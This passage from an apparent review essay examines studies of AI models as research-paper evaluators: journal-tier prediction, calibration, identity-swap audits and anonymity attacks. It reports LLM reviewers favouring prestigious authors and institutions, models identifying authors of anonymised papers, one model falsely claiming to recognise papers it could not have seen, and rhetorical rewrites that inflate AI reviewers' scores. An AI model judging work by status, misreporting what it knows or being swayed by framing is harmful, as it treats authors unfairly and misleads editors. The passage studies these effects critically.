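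The psychology model's accuracy is also surprisingly high if it is predicting referees' judgments. The model named the correct tier out of four 85.5% of the time from about 150 words, whereas the two NeurIPS committees, which read the same full papers, agreed on only about three-quarters of their decisions to accept or reject. Something more regular than refereeing may largely determine the tier. Authors decide where to submit, and a researcher who studies prayer may send a paper to a journal of religion before any editor has judged it. A journal-tier label therefore reflects authors' choices as well as gatekeepers' decisions.

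The closest thing to a test on unseen journals applied the models trained on management to the other seven fields, where their average accuracy ranged from 32.4% to 37.9%. For one mid-sized model, training on management raised the average from 27.6% to 33.3%, while training on each field's own journals raised it to 65.0%. Only about 15% of the improvement carried over. But other fields have their own questions and methods, so someone with excellent judgment in management might struggle with them too. The result is weak evidence that social scientists share some standards. It doesn't show how much of the remaining improvement comes from judgment specific to a field and how much comes from familiarity with its journals.

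A direct test would be fairly easy. In a field with many journals, researchers could train a model on all but two journals from each tier, then compare its accuracy on the included and excluded journals. Political science has 40 journals on its list and sociology has 45, which should be enough.

### Shorter pitches and older records

Gong and colleagues also tested whether their management models relied on superficial features of the text. They replaced each pitch with a statement of 40 to 60 words that left out much of the theoretical framing and most claims about the study's contribution. The large model's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, while the smallest commercial model's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The researchers conclude that the large model can still judge pitches without surface cues.

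The large model seems not to rely much on phrasing. But the shorter statements keep the subject of the study and sometimes its design, so a model that relied on topic would also pass this test. For example, the short version of the video-game pitch still mentions applicants, résumés, gaming, team sports and levels of skill.

The small model's accuracy may have dropped sharply because it relied mostly on framing and phrasing, or because it performs poorly on unfamiliar formats. Either way, two models with nearly the same held-out accuracy had learned quite different things from the same record. A developer who compared them only on full pitches would have preferred the small one.

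In another experiment, Gong and colleagues trained a model on 3,368 management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on the articles from 2025 onwards. It scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles, and it predicted "exceptional" about 50% too often. The researchers infer that the underlying standard stays the same while the threshold for meeting it rises, as journals receive more submissions and accept a smaller share. A journal hierarchy that lasts because the same journals keep publishing the same subjects would also explain the result. The older training set was a quarter smaller, which may account for some of the difference in scores.

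They also trained a model to write out its reasoning before naming a tier. It earned full reward for the right tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one, provided its answer agreed with its reasoning. Its accuracy reached only 40.3%. Gong and colleagues suggest that taste is tacit, so putting it into words interferes with judgment. This is plausible, since people often judge better than they can explain. But the result would also make sense if the most useful cues were ones nobody would give as a reason, such as which journal usually publishes a topic.

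### What the models' confidence measures

When a well-calibrated evaluator gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy over the eight fields was about 9 percentage points for the best-calibrated of the three trained models and 63 points for GPT-5.5 without training. When Gong and colleagues kept only the 10% of predictions in which the trained models were most confident, 94.6% were correct on average.

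The researchers propose sending these confident cases straight to fast acceptance or rejection, but they measured confidence against the same journal tiers. If 95% of pitches about religious belief come from low-tier journals, a model that gives each of them a 95% chance of being "limited" is perfectly calibrated. An author with an outstanding idea on that subject would then get a quick, confident rejection. Confidence tends to be highest where the record is most regular, and a consistent bias can make the record more regular.

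Agreement between models has the same weakness, because models can share a mistake, particularly when they all learned from the same labels. All four management models agreed on 14 of the 30 top-tier pitches, rating each "exceptional". They also agreed on 12 second-tier pitches but were wrong about six of them.

### Tests on finished work

Every pitch in these tests came from a published article, so even the studies labeled "limited" had appeared in a minor journal rather than being rejected everywhere. The problem of selective labels arises again here, because journals also receive many submissions that are never published anywhere, and the tests don't measure how well the models would handle them.

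The pitches also describe finished research. Another language model wrote them from the articles, with instructions to preserve the authors' terminology, level of certainty and any lack of polish. The main paper says that the pitches omit the methods, but that model was told to include the methodological approach, and the video-game pitch describes the experiment's design. Referees at a leading journal may have made the authors sharpen their question or rethink their theory before publication. Real proposals have not had that review, so the models being tested could do considerably worse on them.

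Gong and colleagues acknowledge several of the limits. They tested only the social sciences and had a human comparison only for management. Their explanation for the differences between fields is a hypothesis, because they have no independent measure of how standardised each field's publishing is. They also accept that good calibration does not remove selection bias from the record.

Even a perfect judge of ideas would sometimes disagree with the journal tiers, and Gong and colleagues don't estimate how much this limits accuracy on their test. Huang and Zhou could estimate the limit for ICLR because each paper has about four reviews. From how much the reviewers disagreed, they calculated that a perfect judge of the reviewers' shared judgment would reach a correlation of only 0.815 with the average scores. A journal tier is a single outcome, so nobody can calculate the limit in the same way.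 Without an estimate of the limit, a low score could result from either a poor evaluator or a noisy record.

### Rounds of review at a science journal

*FirstPass* (Singh, Luitel and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to the natural sciences. Since November 2022, *Nature Communications* has published the referees' reports and authors' replies for the articles it accepts. The researchers collected 3,668 of these exchanges from biology, chemistry, neuroscience, physics and earth science, and trained a model to predict whether an article's review would be standard (two rounds) or extended (three or more).

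The model was right 80.5% of the time, 10.4 points better than an untrained Gemini model from Google. An earlier version, whose training penalty covered the input text as well as the answer, was right only 62.0% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored higher than that, so the 80.5% is less impressive than it would be if the two outcomes were equally common.

The journal accepted all of these articles, so the label comes from real editorial decisions other than whether to accept or reject. A third round of review might mean that a paper was weak, that it was unusually ambitious, or that one referee was hard to satisfy. It could also reflect status bias if referees ask less of well-known authors. Accuracy on this label is therefore weak evidence that the model could pick out the better papers.

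### Pairs of papers matched by author or topic

Tong and colleagues trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair has more citations, an outcome with its own problems as a measure of quality. A model sees each pair in both orders and must be right both times to be counted correct, so random guessing would score 25%. On 1,000 new pairs, training raised the accuracy of the larger of the two main models from 69.7% to 82.7% and that of the smaller from 58.1% to 77.3%. The larger model slightly outscored GPT-5.4 (81.6%). The trained models reasoned in words before answering, an approach that worked poorly for Gong and colleagues, but they had far more training examples and an easier question than Gong and colleagues' models did.

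Training still added 11.9 points to each model's accuracy on papers from September to December 2025, after the underlying models were released. The improvement therefore doesn't come from memorized citation counts.

The evaluator also predicted reviewers' judgments, which it had never trained on. Tong and colleagues tested whether it could pick the paper with higher review scores in each of 611 pairs of ICLR submissions. Training on citations raised the larger model's accuracy from 76.8% to 88.5%. Most of the reviews were double-blind, so the model seems to have learned something that referees value even when they can't see who wrote the paper.

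However, the ICLR test was easy. The researchers kept only submissions on which the reviewers were confident and mostly agreed, then took the top and bottom 10% by score each year. The typical pair was 6.1 points apart on a scale from 1 to 10. A conference needs little help telling such papers apart, since the difficult decisions concern papers near the middle.

The model's accuracy at predicting which papers attracted more attention online also rose, from 78.1% to 86.3%. A paper's merit might raise its citations, review scores and online attention, but so might a popular topic. The improvement carried over less well to biology, where the larger model's score on 160 pairs of preprints rose from 65.0% to 70.6%, a difference of nine pairs.

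Tong and colleagues ran two further tests to try to rule out simple explanations. The first used 541 pairs of papers, with both papers in a pair linked to the same computer scientist in CSRankings, a ranking of university departments that lists their faculty. The two papers also appeared in the same quarter of the same year and in the same narrow arXiv categories. The second test used 245 pairs of papers on closely related topics from the same year, matched using a model that converts each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. In these tests, training improved the two models by 8.3 to 11.8 points.

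In the same-author test, training helped even though one researcher had written both papers. The model must therefore have learned more from the titles and abstracts than how to guess which paper came from the more famous researcher or university. The gains were smaller than the 13.0 and 19.2 points on the main test. Author cues may account for part of the main-test gains, but the same-author pairs were also harder, because the papers could be as few as 12 citations apart, compared with at least 32 in the main test.

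A model can get a perfect score on this test and keep all of its status bias. In the invented pool, the trained model gave high-status authors a 20-point advantage and good papers a 40-point one. If each pair held one good and one weak paper by the same author, that model would choose the good one every time, because its status bias would add the same amount to both papers' scores.

The two papers in a same-author pair share one faculty member, but their other authors may differ, and one paper might have a famous collaborator or a company's research team behind it. The papers can also differ greatly in how fashionable they are, even within the same category. Matching by topic removes much of that difference, but topic-matched papers can have entirely different authors. No set of pairs matched both the author and the precise topic, so some of the gain could come from fashion in the same-author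 test and from reputation in the topic-matched test.

Researchers could test the effect of status more directly by choosing pairs of papers on similar topics with nearly equal citation counts, one by a well-known group and one by an unknown group. If the evaluator usually rated the well-known group's paper higher, it would be giving status more weight than even the citation record supports. An evaluator that showed no such pattern could still reproduce whatever advantage famous authors already have in citations.

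## Audits that change only the author's identity

In the laureate experiment with Vernon Smith's paper, different reviewers received the same manuscript under different names. AI evaluators are easier to test this way. A person would recognise the paper the second time, but a model in a fresh session has no memory of it, so an auditor can have the same model judge the paper under every name.

The auditor removes anything that identifies the real authors from the manuscript, then adds a line naming an author or institution. The auditor assigns these lines at random or uses every line on every paper, and keeps the manuscript and the rest of the prompt unchanged. The model scores each version in a separate session, several times if its answers vary. The auditor then subtracts each paper's score under the low-status line from its score under the high-status line. In the formula score = Q + bS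 + e, Q is the same in both versions and cancels out. The noise, e, averages out over many papers, which leaves b, the status bias. Adding a version with no author line shows whether famous authors gain, unknown authors lose, or both.

An early audit, *Are We There Yet?* (2024), replaced the author names on papers with those of three winners of the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize. Auditors need several labels of each kind because even an irrelevant label can affect a score. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) changed only the filename and found small effects with no clear direction.

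### Current models and a stated reputation

The most recent large audit, *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used 600 submissions to ICLR's 2026 meeting, chosen from the whole range of human review scores. Five models rated them: Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. By default, a model read the title, abstract and introduction, then gave a rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, where 4 is a borderline rejection and 6 a weak acceptance. One version had no author line, and the others described the author without a name. The descriptions ranged from "a less established researcher with limited prior publications" to "a senior researcher well known in the field, with over 100,000 citations".

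Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol rated the same paper higher with the highest-reputation author description than with the lowest, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on average. The gap for Claude Opus 5 was 0.5 points, equivalent to raising one paper in four by one step on the scale and leaving the rest unchanged. Averaged over all five models, the highest description raised ratings and the lowest reduced them, compared with no author line.

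Half a point is a bigger difference in these models' ratings than in human reviewers' ratings, because the models use less of the scale. They gave average ratings of 4.3 to 5.6 to papers that people had rated 2.7, and 5.7 to 6.5 to papers that people had rated 6.4. The gap between the two groups of papers was 3.7 points in the human ratings and at most 2.2 points in the models' ratings. For Opus 5, the author's stated reputation therefore changed the rating by more than a fifth of the difference between a weak submission and a strong one.

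The size of the average effect is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for the same default prompt and text. The average gap over the five models is 0.32 points in a comparison of how much text the models read, but 0.18 in a comparison of three differently worded prompts. The results for individual models fit 0.32 better. If the gap was 0.2 for one model, 0.6 for another, 0.5 for Opus 5 and at least 0.2 for a fourth, these gaps add up to at least 1.5 points, and the average over five models is about 0.3 if GPT-5.6 Sol had no gap. For the average to be 0.18, GPT-5.6 Sol would have to favour the less established author by about 0.6 points, and Zhao and colleagues report no such result. The second figure may come from a separate run or be a mistake. The gap is positive in every comparison, so the direction of the effect is not in doubt.

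The contrast is also more extreme and explicit than anything in a real submission. Papers list names, usually several, but not each author's citation count.

### Human reviewers at the same conference

Zhao and colleagues also looked for a reputation effect among ICLR's human reviewers, using over 18,000 reviewed submissions. ICLR hides authors' names but lets authors post their papers on arXiv, where reviewers can find them. The researchers called a paper "open" if it was on arXiv before reviewing began on October 10, 2025, and "blind" if it had not appeared there by the time of the decisions. They excluded papers posted in between. They then sorted authors' institutions into ten tiers, mostly by world university ranking, and measured how much ratings rose with each tier.

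| How a paper's tier was set | Rise per tier, blind | Rise per tier, open | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.306 |
| Author from the top-ranked institution | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.041 |
| Average of all authors | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.008 |

Ratings rose more steeply with institutional prestige for open papers than for blind ones, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the three measures. Between the lowest and highest tiers, it was 0.06 to 0.19 points. Blind papers from prestigious institutions still had most of the advantage. Some of that advantage presumably reflects better work, and some may come from reviewers who recognised the authors anyway. A model trained on ICLR's scores would learn from both.

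The difference was largest near the borderline between rejection and acceptance. Ratings cluster there, so a small bonus for every author from a prestigious university would move the most papers across a threshold in that range, even if reviewers gave borderline papers no special treatment.

Researchers chose whether to post a preprint, and open papers came from more prestigious institutions (average world rank 343, compared with 427 for blind papers). Zhao and colleagues therefore describe the measured difference in review outcomes as an upper bound on the effect of reputation. That would be right if, for example, leading groups post their best papers early while other groups post good and bad papers alike. But many reviewers never look up a preprint, which makes the measured difference smaller than the effect of seeing a name. Because these two biases work in opposite directions, the true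 effect could be larger or smaller than the one measured. An earlier analysis of five years of ICLR by Zhang and colleagues, which Zhao and colleagues cite, is some evidence against a large effect. It found that posting early made little difference to acceptance, and about as little for well-known authors as for others. If reviewers were looking authors up and rewarding reputation, posting should have helped well-known authors more.

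The human estimate is smaller than most of the models' gaps, but this doesn't show that models are more biased than people, because the prompt stated the author's reputation outright and a reviewer had to find it.

### Which effects survive correction

Of these audits, *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected the most responses but used the fewest papers. It collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, about ten articles from *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal. The researchers invented 40 authors whose names signalled gender and ethnic background, and assigned each in turn to Harvard, Stanford and two less prestigious public universities in the same states, Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus. For each of five prompts, the model judged every combination of name, university and article 50 times,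 giving 80,000 responses, plus 500 without an author. In two prompts it acted as an editor, scoring the paper and deciding whether to reject it without review. In the other three it acted as a reviewer, scoring the paper, writing comments and making a recommendation.

A less prestigious university lowered the editor's score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%, so a score of 85 would fall by less than a point. The researchers then split the results by field, gender and ethnicity, which took many statistical tests. With 40 tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 87%. To correct for this, they used Holm's method, which compares the smallest of 40 p-values with 5% divided by 40, the next with 5% divided by 39, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

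| Effect | Size | Survives correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Low prestige, editor's score, physical sciences | −0.5% | Yes |
| Low prestige, editor's score, biological sciences | −1.1% | Yes |
| Low prestige, editor's score, social sciences | −1.7% | Yes |
| Low prestige, reviewer's score, physical sciences | −0.5% | Yes |
| Low prestige, reviewer's score, biological sciences | −1.1% | No |
| Low prestige, reviewer's rejections, all fields | +0.5 points | No |
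| Extra penalty for women at low-prestige universities, reviewer's score | −0.6% | Yes |
| Extra penalty for women at low-prestige universities, reviewer's rejections | +1.6 points | Yes |
| Black authors at high-prestige universities, reviewer's rejections | +1.2 points | No |

The two rows about women compare the gap between women and men at low-prestige universities with the same gap at Harvard and Stanford. After correction, the difference between the two gaps is significant, but neither gap is significant by itself. A few other effects of gender and ethnicity on scores also remain significant, but none is larger than half a percent.

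Howell and colleagues also report that revealing an identity reduced the reviewer's rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. This drop could be due to chance. The baseline is the 500 anonymous responses, of which about 41 recommended rejection, and by a rough calculation, sampling error alone gives the estimate a margin of slightly over 2 points in either direction. The paper's own margin of about 0.7 points is probably too narrow because the calculation groups responses by author name, which puts all the anonymous ones into a single group.

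The audit is also limited because it used only ten articles. Fifty repetitions measure very precisely how the model rates one article but provide no information about other articles. All ten articles had already passed review at a selective journal, and Howell and colleagues expect a larger prestige penalty for papers closer to rejection.

To see what a model might associate with the names and universities, the researchers asked another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to write 8,000 CVs for the same invented authors. In these CVs, authors at the less prestigious universities had roughly 37% as many publications and 26% as many citations as those at Harvard and Stanford. They were also much less likely to have tenure, although in reality tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. The model gave tenure to 31.1% of women and 54.6% of men, compared with 40.8% and 53.7% in national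 data.

Howell and colleagues suggest that such beliefs explain the lower scores. This is plausible for prestige, though the model that wrote the CVs isn't the one that reviewed the papers. The explanation fits gender less well, because the gap between men and women is large in the CVs but almost absent in the reviews. A model can evidently associate a group with weaker careers without scoring that group's papers much lower.

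### Preferences too small to change a rating

A model that must answer with a whole number may have a bias too small to change that number. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) looked for such biases in nine models. They took 252 submissions to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted, and attributed each to authors from eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities.

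Before a model prints a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible answer. Suppose it gives 5 a probability of 10%, 6 a probability of 70% and 7 a probability of 20%. It prints 6, but its expected rating is 6.1. If listing a more prestigious university for the author changes the probabilities of 6 and 7 to 60% and 30%, the model still prints 6, but its expected rating is 6.2.

For accepted papers, the printed ratings of Ministral 8B, a small open model, favoured the highly ranked university in 4.3% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 1.5%, and tied in the rest. Its expected ratings favoured the highly ranked university in 68.6% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 26.6%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe this as a hidden bias, which training the model to behave acceptably may have masked but not removed.

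Rounding is a simpler explanation. With ties left out, the highly ranked university won 74% of the comparisons of printed ratings and 72% of the comparisons of expected ratings, so the preference was no more lopsided in the expected ratings. Expected ratings are finer and pick up small differences that rounding turns into ties. Because even a difference of a hundredth of a point counts as a win, the 68.6% figure measures how consistent the preference is but not how large.

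A small preference can still change the decision on a paper near the cutoff. The researchers set each model's cutoff to match ICLR's acceptance rate, then compared decisions with and without an author line. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small Google model, adding a lower-ranked university moved 17.5% of accepted papers below the cutoff, while adding a highly ranked one moved 10.3% below it. Among rejected papers, 10.3% rose above the cutoff with a lower-ranked university and 16.7% with a highly ranked one. Adding an author from either university therefore changed many decisions, and the university's rank accounts for a difference of 6 or 7 percentage points.

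Other signs of standing had effects in the same direction. Nearly all the models rated a senior researcher above an undergraduate more often than the reverse, and all of them favoured an author with 100 publications at leading venues over one with none. Some reviews mentioned the affiliation openly. One called coming from Carnegie Mellon "a good sign", and another listed the University of Lagos as a minor concern because it might lack resources.

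But the universities differ in more than rank. The lower-ranked group includes universities in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, and the researchers chose authors' names to match the country. So part of the measured prestige bias could be a response to nationality or ethnic background. Howell and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing universities in the same state.

### What a model knows about a name

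Zhao and colleagues stated the author's reputation in their prompts, but an ordinary author line affects a model only if the model already associates something with the name. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, tested both kinds of cue on four older models. They attached invented CVs, some impressive and some not, to 500 abstracts, and the names of famous researchers to another 1,000. Both cues affected scores, and the smaller models were more resistant. Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they have learned more about who is famous.

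A larger test of real names used economics papers. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) first had GPT-4o-mini rate 30 papers, and found that a prominent author or elite university raised ratings by about 2 to 3%. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), an expanded version of the study, used 330 papers and four models. Each paper appeared in 27 versions: ten with leading economists as authors, ten with invented names, six with a university and one with no author or university. The models rated each version from 1 (definite rejection) to 6 (accept as is) for a top-five economics journal.

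| Model | Leading male economist | MIT | Published in a journal ranked 76th–100th instead of 1st–25th |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.39 | +0.22 | −0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.12 | −0.61 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.40 | +0.12 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | +0.23 | +0.11 | −0.27 |

The first two columns compare a paper with its own anonymous version. The last compares different papers, and the models weren't told which journal had published them. For three of the models, a leading economist's name was worth more than two-thirds of the gap between journals near the top of the ranking and journals near the bottom. Claude 3.5 Haiku ignored famous names but still favoured MIT, so an audit that changed only names would have missed that bias.

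Fame explains only part of GPT-4o-mini's effect. The paper reports that invented names made no significant difference, but its results table shows that they raised this model's ratings by about 0.1 points. A leading male economist's name therefore raised ratings by about 0.31 points more than an invented man's name did.

In the three models that responded to fame, leading women gained 0.05 to 0.10 points less than leading men. The gap may reflect fame rather than gender, since the top five women in the ranking of economists may be less famous than the top five men, and the invented names show no consistent gap between women and men. Pataranutaporn and colleagues warn against comparing their effects with those in the laureate experiment, because the papers they used had already appeared in journals, while the laureate's was an unreviewed draft that might still have needed substantial revision.

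### A null result

Alharbi's August 2026 audit, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of identity. It tested two open models that can read figures as well as text on 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave average scores of 7.43 with no author listed, 7.44 with a prestigious affiliation and 7.38 with an obscure one. Pixtral-Large's scores were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. Alharbi also planted errors in 55 of the papers, and the models were about equally likely to find them whoever the author was.

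These models barely responded to quality either. When they read only the text, they gave almost the same scores, between 7.0 and 7.2, to papers that ICLR's reviewers had clearly rejected and papers the reviewers had clearly accepted. A model that gives nearly everything a 7 will seem fair in any identity swap. The gaps of 0.05 and 0.06 points between prestigious and obscure affiliations are tiny, but they are not obviously small next to a range of 0.2. Alharbi reads the results as a sign of limited ability rather than bias, but they are better evidence that the models have limited ability than that they are unbiased.

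The obscure institutions were also fictitious, so a model can't have learned anything about them, though it may have learned to rate a real university with a low ranking less favorably.

### Prejudice or reasonable inference

An evaluator that favours prestigious authors might be prejudiced, or it might be making a sensible guess. Suppose papers from ranked universities deserve a 6 on average and other papers a 5. A reader who thinks a paper deserves a 7, but isn't confident, might give equal weight to that impression and the group's average. The paper would then get 6.5 if it came from a ranked university and 6 if it didn't. Each score is the best available estimate, so this would be statistical discrimination.

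Howell and colleagues reject this defence for their audit. They argue that because the text was identical in every version, the university carried no information about the work, and a model that lowered its score anyway was responding to status. They also consider a version based on scarcity, in which an editor with limited space passes over a seemingly weaker paper because a famous laboratory will probably send something better. Their model judged each paper alone, with no limit on how many it could accept, so scarcity can't explain its lower scores.

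The reply about scarcity is convincing, but the first argument is weaker. The university was uninformative only because the researchers had assigned it at random, which the model couldn't detect. Outside the experiment, affiliation may indicate strengths that a manuscript doesn't show. The audit shows that prestige caused the difference in scores, which is prestige bias by definition, but not that a model using prestige would be less accurate on real submissions.

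If the inference defence is right, a reader who knows more about a paper should rely less on its origin. If the reader in the example had checked everything and put nine-tenths of the weight on the impression, the two scores would be 6.9 and 6.8, and the gap would shrink from half a point to a tenth. Zhao and colleagues varied how much of each paper the models read. The reputation gap was 0.39 points with the abstract alone, 0.32 with the introduction added and 0.32 with the full main text. The gap did not shrink at the last step, but this is only weak evidence against the defence, because these differences are smaller than the unexplained one between 0.32 and 0.18, and the models may have extracted little from the full text, which they received as page images.

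Inference also requires accurate beliefs. The invented CVs exaggerated the gap in tenure between men and women and reversed the real relationship between tenure and prestige, so at least some of what models associate with authors is wrong. Even accurate beliefs can distort a decision if an editor counts them twice. The editor may already have allowed for the author's university before reading a model's score that also includes it.

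A model can use prestige and still judge the work. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o referee papers from 2024 finance conferences. Papers that it scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in one of the three leading finance journals within two years. This held after the researchers controlled for the authors' universities, publications and editorial posts, so the scores contained information that the authors' standing did not. But the result is compatible with a large status bias, because controlling for standing removes any bonus for a famous name, however large, from the comparison.

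Papers' later outcomes would be better evidence. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) makes this point about ICLR's human decisions, where a gap in acceptance between papers with equal scores "is not yet discrimination". If evaluators mark down authors from less prestigious institutions without good reason, those authors' rejected papers should later do better than other rejected papers with the same scores.

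### The same swap before and after training

All the models in these audits were general-purpose. Their developers trained them on text and then on people's preferences about answers, but nobody had fine-tuned them on the decisions of a particular journal or conference. The audits therefore show associations the models learned from general training, not from a gatekeeping record. They reveal little about evaluators like those of Gong and colleagues, because fine-tuning on a record might change how a model responds to names.

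Fine-tuning could increase or reduce the bias. If well-known authors wrote most of the papers in top journals, a model that saw names during training would learn to rely on names more. If names predicted the decisions less well than the model's existing bias implied, training would make it rely on them less.

A direct test would run the same swap before and after fine-tuning. Researchers would measure the gap between high-status and low-status author lines in an ordinary model, train it on a record that includes the real author lines, and measure the gap again on new papers. They would also train a second copy on the same papers and decisions, but with the author lines shuffled so that names no longer predict the decisions. Both copies would learn the format and the journals' strictness, but only the first could learn which authors the journals had favoured. A larger gap in the first copy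 would show that it had learned to use names from the record. Comparing the first copy's gap before and after training would show whether the record had strengthened or weakened any bias the model already had.

The raw gaps could mislead, because training also changes how much of the scale a model uses. Suppose that before training, a famous name adds 0.2 points and good papers score 0.5 points above weak ones. After training, the name adds 0.4 points and good papers score 2 points above weak ones. The effect of the name has doubled, but it has fallen from 40% of the quality gap to 20%. Researchers should report both the raw effect and its size relative to the quality gap, along with how many decisions the name swap changes at a realistic cutoff. If an evaluator answers with one of four tiers, they could compare the probabilities of the tier words to detect changes too small to alter the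 answer, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues did with ratings.

If the test uses authors who appear in the training record, the model may have memorized which tier their articles had. Testing it with authors who are not in the record, at universities that are, would show whether it had learned something more general about prestige.

None of the audits described here included this test, though fine-tuning is cheap and the articles behind Gong and colleagues' pitches have public author lists. A positive result would show that the evaluator had learned to favour some authors. As with any identity swap, it would not show that the journals' editors were biased.

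### Evaluators that never see names

Most evaluators trained on gatekeeping records receive only a paper's text, so swapping the author's identity changes neither their input nor the score. The score gap is zero even if the evaluator has learned to reward a style common in high-status papers, as the text-only model did in the four-group example.

Adding an author line just for the audit doesn't solve the problem. The records used to train the evaluator had no such lines, so any response to one would come from its general training or from the unfamiliar format. The evaluator might ignore the names and still reward the habits of style that distinguish famous laboratories.

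An auditor could try changing those habits instead, such as by rewriting an unknown author's abstract in the style of a leading group. But the rewriting might also make the abstract clearer, and then it would deserve a higher score. Changing the topic would mean comparing two different papers. The auditor can still measure how accurately the text alone reveals the author's standing. Islev and colleagues proved that this accuracy determines how much of a record's bias can reach the evaluator.

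## What anonymised text still reveals

An evaluator that never sees a name can still respond to the author's standing if the text reveals it. The model may recognise the paper from its training data. The topic and references may point to a particular research group. The work may also be polished or expensive in ways that well-funded groups can most easily afford. Status bias can affect a score this way only if the text reveals something about the author's standing and the evaluator responds to it. Most studies have tested only one of these conditions.

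### Papers the model already knows

While preparing their audit, Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could correctly name who wrote six of their ten *PNAS* articles. The model had no internet access, and the articles came out after its training data ended. The researchers attribute this to preprints and early press coverage, which had put the titles and names into the training data. They altered the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify anyone.

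Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, tested much newer models. Each model saw only titles: 60 from ICLR 2026 submissions, whose outcomes were already public, 30 from submissions still under review for 2027, and 20 that Guo had invented. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, recognised 28 and 24 of the 2026 papers. They named a first author for 27 and 24 of these, all correctly. Neither recognised an invented title. Two recent OpenAI models recognised none of the 60 papers, and two Gemini 4 models recognised one and three.

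Opus 5.5 recognised 10 of the 15 papers that ICLR had chosen for talks, 6 of 15 rejected papers and 4 of 15 withdrawn ones. The groups are small, but the pattern makes sense if people discuss successful papers more. Of the 30 submissions still under review, Opus 5.5 recognised 2 and Fable 5.2 recognised 1. Recognition is therefore a bigger problem for tests on past decisions than for judging new work, unless that work has already circulated widely.

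It is less clear that recognition raises scores. An older model, Opus 4.6, stated in 11 of its reviews of 2026 papers that it recognised the paper, and it accepted all 11, when its usual rates predicted about five. But it made the same statement about 19 submissions for 2027 that first appeared on arXiv three to nine months after the model's release, so it can't have seen them in training. Perhaps those papers resembled familiar work, or the model tends to add such statements to reviews that are already favourable. Opus 5.5, which does recognise many authors, accepted five of the 14 papers it said it recognised, the number Guo's estimate predicted.

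### References and topic

A model can also identify who wrote a paper that was not in its training data. In *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on papers by 2,070 authors who had each posted at least 100 papers on arXiv. They removed names and affiliations from the top of each paper, then tested whether the model could identify one of the paper's authors.

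| What the model used | New papers attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| Full text and references | 73.4% |
| Full text | 70.0% |
| First 512 words and references | 60.5% |
| References alone | 54.3% |
| First 512 words | 49.7% |
| References without self-citations | 43.3% |

A random guess would be right about once in 2,000 attempts. The references-only versions used just the surnames of cited authors, so whom a paper cites is very informative even without self-citations. But the references added little once the model had the full text.

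The test was easier than real anonymous review in one way, because every paper had an author among the 2,070 candidates. The candidates were also all prolific, and the model identified those with more papers more accurately. Established researchers may therefore be easier to identify from their text than newcomers. An evaluator could then favour papers whose authors it can identify, even with no specific bias against the others.

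Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models only a paper's title and abstract and asked them to rank five possible authors. Random guessing would put the right author first 20% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, did so 42% of the time, about twice the chance rate, while twenty researchers given the same task did so only 11% of the time. Gloire and Mitra emphasise the nearly fourfold gap between the model and the researchers, but part of that gap comes from the researchers scoring below chance.

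The model seems to identify authors mostly by topic. Gloire and Mitra formed a shortlist for each paper by taking the fewest candidates who together received at least half of the model's confidence. When the four wrong candidates came from unrelated fields, the shortlist averaged 1.82 names and included the real author 84% of the time. When the wrong candidates came from the scholarly database OpenAlex and worked on very similar problems, the shortlist averaged 2.78 names and included the author only about 51% of the time. Random shortlists of the same average length would include the author 56% of the time. This hardest version of the test therefore doesn't support their conclusion that authors remain identifiable among close colleagues.

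An evaluator can still favour prestigious groups without identifying individuals, by learning which topics those groups tend to study. Gong and colleagues' machine-written pitches have no references and probably little of an author's personal style, but they do state the topic.

### Wording and framing

Style experiments test the other condition, whether a model's scores respond to presentation. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 120 submissions to ICLR 2026. Two models rewrote each paper, changing one of six presentation features at a time, in two opposite directions, with instructions to preserve the methods, results and reported numbers. Five models, including GPT-5.5, then reviewed the papers. GPT-5.5 had also done half of the rewriting.

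For three features, all concerning how a paper framed its claims and evidence, the scores of the two opposite versions differed by an average of 0.4 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. For the other three, the difference was less than 0.15 points, and more complex vocabulary and sentences made almost no difference. When overall scores changed, soundness and contribution scores usually changed with them more closely than presentation scores did. The reviewing models apparently took framing as a sign of scientific merit.

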